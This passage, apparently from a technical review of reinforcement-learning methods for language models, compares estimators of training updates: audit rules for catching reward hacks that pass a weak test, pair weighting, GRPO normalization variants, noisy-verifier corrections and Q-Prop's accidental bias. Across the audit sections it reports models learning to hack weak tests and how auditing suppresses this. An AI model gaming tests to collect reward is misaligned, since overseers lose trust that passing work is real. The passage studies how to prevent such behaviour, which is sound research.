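A result from frozen samples describes one update, and the bias can change when the policy changes. Gupta's model is simple enough to repeat the calculation at every policy, and the outcome depends on the group size. With independent draws and groups of eight, the expected standardized update favours the risky action for every possible mix of the two actions. A policy that followed it would end up always taking the risky action and earn 0.8 instead of 0.9. With groups of sixteen, the expected update makes the risky action more likely when it is rare and less likely when it is common. The policy would therefore settle close to an even mix, where the bias cancels the true signal, instead of reaching the best action.

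No one can repeat the calculation at every policy for a language model, so Li and colleagues tested how well a single calculation at the frozen starting checkpoint predicts training. They computed the average push on hacks for about 1,000 prompts and used its sign to predict whether training would suppress hacking. The prediction was correct in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance. They did not compare it with a simpler rule, and all the runs came from two environments.

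The size of the push was less informative. One audit rule produced a stronger push against hacks than its rival throughout training but ended with more hacking. A measured cosine is also an imperfect guide. Wei and colleagues note that reusing data from an older policy, averaging over tokens and using AdamW all weaken the link between a gradient's measured direction and a language model's progress.

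## What training runs show

Li and colleagues compared audit methods in full training runs, using the two environments from the first section. In Countdown-Code, they trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-3B, with 32 prompts per step and groups of eight. In the LeetCode environment, they trained a small set of added parameters on Qwen3-4B, with 16 prompts per step and groups of sixteen. Each run lasted 40 steps and started from a model that had already trained on the weak test alone and produced hacks in about a quarter of its outputs. The strong verifier labelled every output for measurement, but the trainer received only the labels that its audit budget covered. "Late" results are averages over the last ten steps.

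### Scaled corrections with and without standardization

In Countdown-Code at p = 0.28, scaled corrections with centred advantages reduced late hacking to 0.82%, but with standardization added, the rate was 19.06%. This agrees with the fourth section's calculation for a group of four hacks and four failures, where the average push on hacks was close to zero.

The comparison used one random seed. However, the centred version kept late hacking below 1% in all three of its seeds, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 19% figure.

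Late correctness, however, was higher with standardization (42.54%) than without it (38.71%). Noise in the updates may be the reason. In the group of eight, when the judge catches one hack, that hack has a centred advantage of −5.75 but a standardized advantage of only −2.42. Standardization may therefore have prevented occasional very large updates, even though it also removed most of the average push against hacking.

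An unbiased estimate can also still give poor results if its target is poorly chosen. Li and colleagues set the target reward for hacks at 0.2, the same as for an honest failure, and late hacking remained at 14.73% under scaled corrections with centred advantages. With that target, a group containing only hacks and honest failures gives no push toward either on average.

### A biased rule that trained better

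Li and colleagues' own method is deliberately biased. Within each batch, it audits whole groups in order of how many outputs the weak test accepted, starting with the fewest, until the budget runs out. A caught hack receives −0.8, which is not divided by an audit probability. Groups with many accepted outputs often get no audits, so their hacks keep the full reward of 1.2. The method is also much less random than the unbiased ones. Once the policy has produced a batch, the only random choices are how to break ties and whether to audit the group at which the budget runs out.

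The reason for starting with these groups is that their hacks get the strongest reinforcement. If k of a group's K outputs are hacks and the rest are honest failures, each uncaught hack has a standardized advantage of

√( (K − 1)(K − k)/(Kk) )

In a group of eight, the normalized advantage is 2.47 for a single hack, 0.94 for each of four hacks and 0.35 for each of seven. Auditing a group also requires one label per accepted output, so each label has more effect in a group with few accepted outputs.

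The table gives the Countdown-Code results for the first seed. The group-level correction is Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman's method from the fourth section, which standardizes advantages and then multiplies them by 1/p.

| Method | Late hacking | Late correctness | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled corrections, centred | 0.82% | 38.71% | 1,341 |
| Scaled corrections, standardized | 19.06% | 42.54% | 1,832 |
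| Group-level correction | 2.19% | 39.77% | 1,429 |
| Fewest passes first, standardized | 0.08% | 43.24% | 1,403 |
| Fewest passes first, centred | 0.00% | 54.30% | 1,559 |
| Full audit | 0.12% | 48.05% | 5,089 |

Li and colleagues then tested the final models on 1,000 new problems, with eight answers per problem. The next table gives the accuracy lead, in percentage points, of the biased rule, which uses standardization.

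| Compared with | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled corrections, centred | 6.1 | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Group-level correction | 8.0 | 11.5 | 10.0 |
| Full audit | −2.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

A t-test on the three differences from scaled corrections gives p-values of 0.040 for accuracy on new problems and 0.055 for late correctness in training. The same test on the differences from the group-level correction gives p-values of about 0.01 and 0.07. With only three seeds, these p-values depend heavily on the assumption that the differences are normally distributed. If two methods were equally good, all three differences would still have the same sign a quarter of the time.

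Unfinished answers do not account for the biased rule's lead over scaled corrections. Scaled corrections left 3.3–13.9% of answers cut off at the length limit, compared with at most 1.6% for the biased rule. But the biased rule still led by 4.5–5.9 points among answers that the grader could read, and doubling the length limit made only 9 of 1,779 cut-off answers correct.

The other difference is standardization, which the biased rule used and the scaled corrections did not. Removing it from the biased rule raised late correctness by 4.45–11.05 points across the three seeds, so the original comparison put the biased rule at a disadvantage. On new problems, this centred version scored 14.0 and 9.4 points higher than the scaled corrections in the two seeds tested. Its responses were also longer, totalling 18–30% more text in training.

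### Noise or the wrong target

The unbiased methods might have lost because they were noisy or because they estimate a poor update. The full audit helps separate these explanations because, for any given batch, the group-level correction gives on average the same advantages as a full audit. If those advantages were a poor target, the full audit should have done badly too. But it stayed within about two points of the biased rule in every seed, while the group-level correction fell 8.0 to 11.5 points behind.

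Li and colleagues also varied how often the group-level correction audits each kind of group. The correction divides by each group's audit probability, so its average stays the same. When they audited groups with few accepted outputs more often, at the same expected budget, accuracy on new problems rose by 6.8 points, to 1.2 points below the biased rule. Because the average was the same and the number of audits was similar, the improvement must come from how the audits were distributed and how noisy the resulting estimate was.

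The variance formula shows why this distribution helps. If the judge audits a group with probability p, the variance of each corrected advantage is (1 − p)/p times the squared change that a full audit would make. In a group whose accepted outputs are all hacks, an audit reverses every standardized advantage, and the squared changes add up to 4(K − 1) regardless of the number of hacks. But auditing a group with k accepted outputs takes k labels. For a fixed expected number of labels, the total variance is lowest when p is proportional to 1/√k, so the judge should audit a group with one accepted output twice as often as a group with four. This calculation ignores differences between score functions.

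The evidence from reallocation is weaker than the evidence from the full-audit comparison. It comes from one seed. Li and colleagues also chose the probabilities using a separate set of 1,000 groups in which the strong verifier had checked all 5,250 accepted outputs, and the training budget of 1,498 audits does not include those checks.

The training runs do not show which part of the randomness causes the harm. When the judge audits only part of a group, chance determines which of several similar hacks receives the penalty. In a LeetCode test on frozen batches, reassigning penalties among the hacks in a group typically changed an update's estimated effect on hacking by 0.85 to 2.2 times the effect's average size. This source of randomness may have hurt scaled corrections, but it cannot explain the losses of the group-level correction, which audits whole groups.

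Noise may also have harmed training partly by biasing the parameter updates. The raw gradient matches that of a full audit on average, but the trainer then limits the gradient's norm to 1, applies AdamW and makes a second update from the same batch with PPO's clipping. These steps are nonlinear, so a noisier gradient can change the average parameter update even when the average gradient is unchanged. The experiments therefore show that an unbiased reward or advantage correction can train worse than a biased one, but not that an unbiased parameter update would.

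### Where biased rules failed

Auditing whole groups in random order, with the same fixed penalty of −0.8, left late hacking at 50.12% in Countdown-Code. In LeetCode, the corresponding rule left it at 36–52% over three seeds, compared with 53% without audits and at most 0.16% when the judge audited the groups with the fewest passes first. Without division by p, random audits apply only a fraction of the intended penalty on average, so the effectiveness of a biased rule depends on which groups are audited.

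Starting with those groups was not enough to prevent hacking at low audit rates. When the LeetCode audit budget was 10% of accepted outputs instead of 33%, late hacking was 40.2% and 45.0% in two seeds. At the same 10% rate, the group-level correction reduced it to 0.82% in one seed. Multiplying the biased rule's changes to the advantages by 3.1, to match the average effect of a full audit, reduced it to 0.04%. Dividing by the audit probability, or otherwise scaling up the correction, may therefore be most useful when audits are rare.

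LeetCode runs also tested the fourth section's comparison between auditing whole groups and auditing outputs independently, with standardized advantages and p = 0.4. With a mild penalty, whole-group audits were slightly better in the calculation. In training, they gave 1.2 points less hacking on average over three seeds, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With a heavy penalty, independent audits were much better in the calculation, and in training they reduced late hacking by 39 and 32 points in two seeds. The bias from standardization was large enough in this case to determine which method worked better.

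Moya and colleagues' method from the first section, which estimates the gradient of hacking, also did poorly. When Li and colleagues trained all the model's parameters, the original rule made the policy collapse within one step. An adapted version, which still rewards hacks in the ordinary update, ended with 64.80% late hacking. Without the step that removes the correction's component along the reward gradient, late hacking was 15.20%. These results come from one seed and an adaptation, so they do not contradict the method's earlier success on a smaller task, but they show that an unbiased estimate can lose its usefulness in later processing.

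### How far the audit results extend

Li and colleagues recorded the methods, main measure and decision rule for each comparison before running it, which makes selective reporting less of a concern. But the experiments cover only two environments and models of three and four billion parameters, and many comparisons use only one seed.

Forty steps may also be too short. In a LeetCode run with a 10% budget and a heavier penalty of −11.5, hacking fell to 2.0% around steps 16–20 but rose to 10.2% in the last five steps. When training continued with a fresh optimizer, hacking reached 44.9% within ten more steps. Short runs also favour low-noise, biased estimators, for the reasons given in the sixth section.

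The strong check in both environments is cheap and assumed to be reliable. No run used an expensive or fallible judge, or an audit rate near 1%. At such a low rate, the unbiased methods should be noisier and a fixed penalty should fall further short, but these experiments don't show which would do more damage.

### Weighted pairs in PAIR

Nomand and colleagues tested several weightings by training Qwen3-1.7B with the method described in the previous section, which leaves some responses unfinished. The table gives the gradient's mean squared error on frozen checkpoints and the average accuracy after training on five mathematics and coding benchmarks. The accuracy for clipped weights combines separately reported averages for mathematics and code.

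| Weighting | Gradient error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact pair weights | 0.145 | 49.2% |
| Self-normalized pair weights | 0.139 | 48.8% |
| Clipped pair weights | 0.152 | 48.5% |
| Weights for single responses | 0.195 | 47.6% |
| No weights | 0.218 | 47.1% |

Self-normalization slightly reduced the gradient error but also lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points. If this difference is real, mean squared error is an imperfect guide to training, as the earlier examples with cosine similarity suggested. But the difference is very small. AIME24, one of the five benchmarks, has only 30 problems, so solving one more would raise the overall average by 0.67 points. Nomand and colleagues planned three training seeds but give no spread for these comparisons.

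The larger differences in performance were in favour of correct weighting. Removing the weights lowered performance by 2.1 points, and using the wrong probabilities lowered it by 1.6. Clipping the weights had no apparent advantage, since it increased both the bias and the total error.

### Normalization and clipping at one billion parameters

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained OLMo-2-0425-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on school mathematics problems with a pass/fail reward, using several variants of GRPO. The standard method divides each response's loss by its length, while four variants divided it by a constant. These four differed in whether they subtracted the group mean and in whether they divided the advantages by the standard deviation, the group mean or nothing. After 80 steps, their average accuracies over two seeds ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%,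 and seeds of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. The variant with centred advantages scored 52.9% and 54.4%, and the standard method scored 52.6% in one seed.

The theory predicts small differences between the four variants. With pass/fail rewards and full checking, the choice of baseline and group divisor affects only the noise and how much each prompt counts, not the direction of a prompt's expected update. Dividing by response length can change that direction because it gives short responses more weight than long ones to the same prompt. None of the four variants does this, yet their average scores were within three points of the standard method's. Hou's results are good evidence that such reweighting matters little in a short run on one task, but they do not cover graded rewards or rare audits, where standardization can favour the wrong output.

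Clipping mattered more in another experiment, where Hou generated 256 responses and trained on eight at a time, so by the end of each batch the data came from a policy more than 30 updates old.

| Treatment of old data | Accuracy, seed 0 | Accuracy, seed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No importance weights | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Unclipped weight for each token | 48.0% | 46.3% |
| PPO's clipping for each token | 53.8% | 52.1% |
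| Clipped ratio for the whole response | 52.3% | 53.1% |

The clipped methods matched the 52.6% that the standard method reached on fresh data. Unclipped weights, which should correct for the old data, did no better than making no correction. These results clearly support accepting the bias from clipping, although unclipped token weights are also biased, because the correct weight for a response is the product of its token weights.

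Hou also reversed 10% of the grader's verdicts at random. Two training runs retained 91% and 106% of the improvement from accurate rewards. Hou attributes this partly to standardization, arguing that the average reward becomes 0.1 + 0.8r, where r is the accurate reward, and that standardization cancels both constants. But this argument averages the noisy rewards before standardizing them, and standardization is nonlinear. The noisy rewards are still 0 or 1, so their standard deviation does not shrink to 0.8 of its original value. For a prompt with a 50% success rate, it stays at 0.5, and the expected update in a large group shrinks to 0.8 of its original length. Hou's other explanation, that the Adam optimizer largely ignores the gradient's overall scale, is more convincing.

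### Correcting a noisy verifier

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, apply an unbiased correction to rewards from a verifier that makes random errors. Let u be the chance that it accepts a wrong answer and v the chance that it rejects a correct one. If it returns the verdict z, which is 0 or 1, the corrected reward is

(z − u)/(1 − u − v)

This averages to 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Like dividing by an audit probability, the correction increases the variance.

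With centred advantages, the correction raised accuracy in all 22 comparisons, which covered models from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems. When the rewards came from existing reward models (neural networks that score answers), accuracy rose by 2.3 to 6.7 points on school mathematics and by 0.1 and 1.5 points on coding problems.

These gains support adjusting the balance between the reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting model when rewards are noisy, but they do not show that removing a bias in direction helped. El Mansouri and colleagues use one value of u and one of v for all prompts, so their correction multiplies every centred advantage by the same constant, 1/(1 − u − v). For one of their reward models, with u = 0.020 and v = 0.392, the constant is 1.70. The correction does not multiply the penalty, so it strengthens the reward relative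 to the penalty. Dividing the penalty's coefficient by 1.70 would have the same effect, apart from the overall scale of the loss.

El Mansouri and colleagues point out that correcting the reward alone should change nothing when advantages are standardized, because standardization cancels both the subtraction and the division. Yet with the 0.6-billion-parameter model, accuracy after the correction fell from 76.47% to 72.82% with one reward model and rose from 72.37% to 73.13% with the other. They interpret the fall as evidence that the standard deviation needs correcting too. But the two updates should be virtually identical, so the 3.65-point difference more likely reflects variation between runs.

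They then replaced the divisor with an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have. Accuracy rose to 79.12% and 75.18%, gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points over no correction. The similar gains are encouraging, but both are smaller than the 3.65-point difference between runs that should have matched.

### An accidental bias in Q-Prop

Researchers had already found a case where bias explained the success of a supposedly unbiased method. Q-Prop, a 2017 method, trained simulated robots using a neural network that predicts each action's advantage. The method subtracts the prediction from the measured advantage to reduce noise, then adds back the exact gradient of the predicted part. The resulting gradient estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

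Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) found in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* that the published code divided the measured part by its standard deviation in the batch but did not rescale the predicted part. If that standard deviation is 10, the measured part has only a tenth of its proper weight relative to the predicted part. Noisier measurements therefore make the update rely more on the network, which increases the bias if the network is wrong.

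One experiment compared the original code with a corrected version that divides both parts of the update by the same number. Over ten seeds on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, the corrected version performed about as well as TRPO, a standard method without the extra network. The original code, with its accidental bias, outperformed both. On CartPole, a simple balancing task, all three performed almost equally. The gains on the robots therefore came from trading bias for lower variance rather than from the unbiased method that the original paper described. All the versions also used a slightly biased estimate of the measured advantage, so "unbiased" here means without additional bias.

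Another method was also biased. Its code fitted the predictions to a batch before using them to compute that batch's gradient, so the predictions were no longer independent of the outcomes. This biased version performed best on Humanoid, but the biased versions were unstable on HalfCheetah.

Tucker and colleagues also improved training without adding bias. The network that predicts future reward usually did not account for how much time remained in an episode, so its predictions were poor near the end. Including the remaining time improved training on all three simulated robots they tested and worked better than the unbiased version of the action-dependent method.
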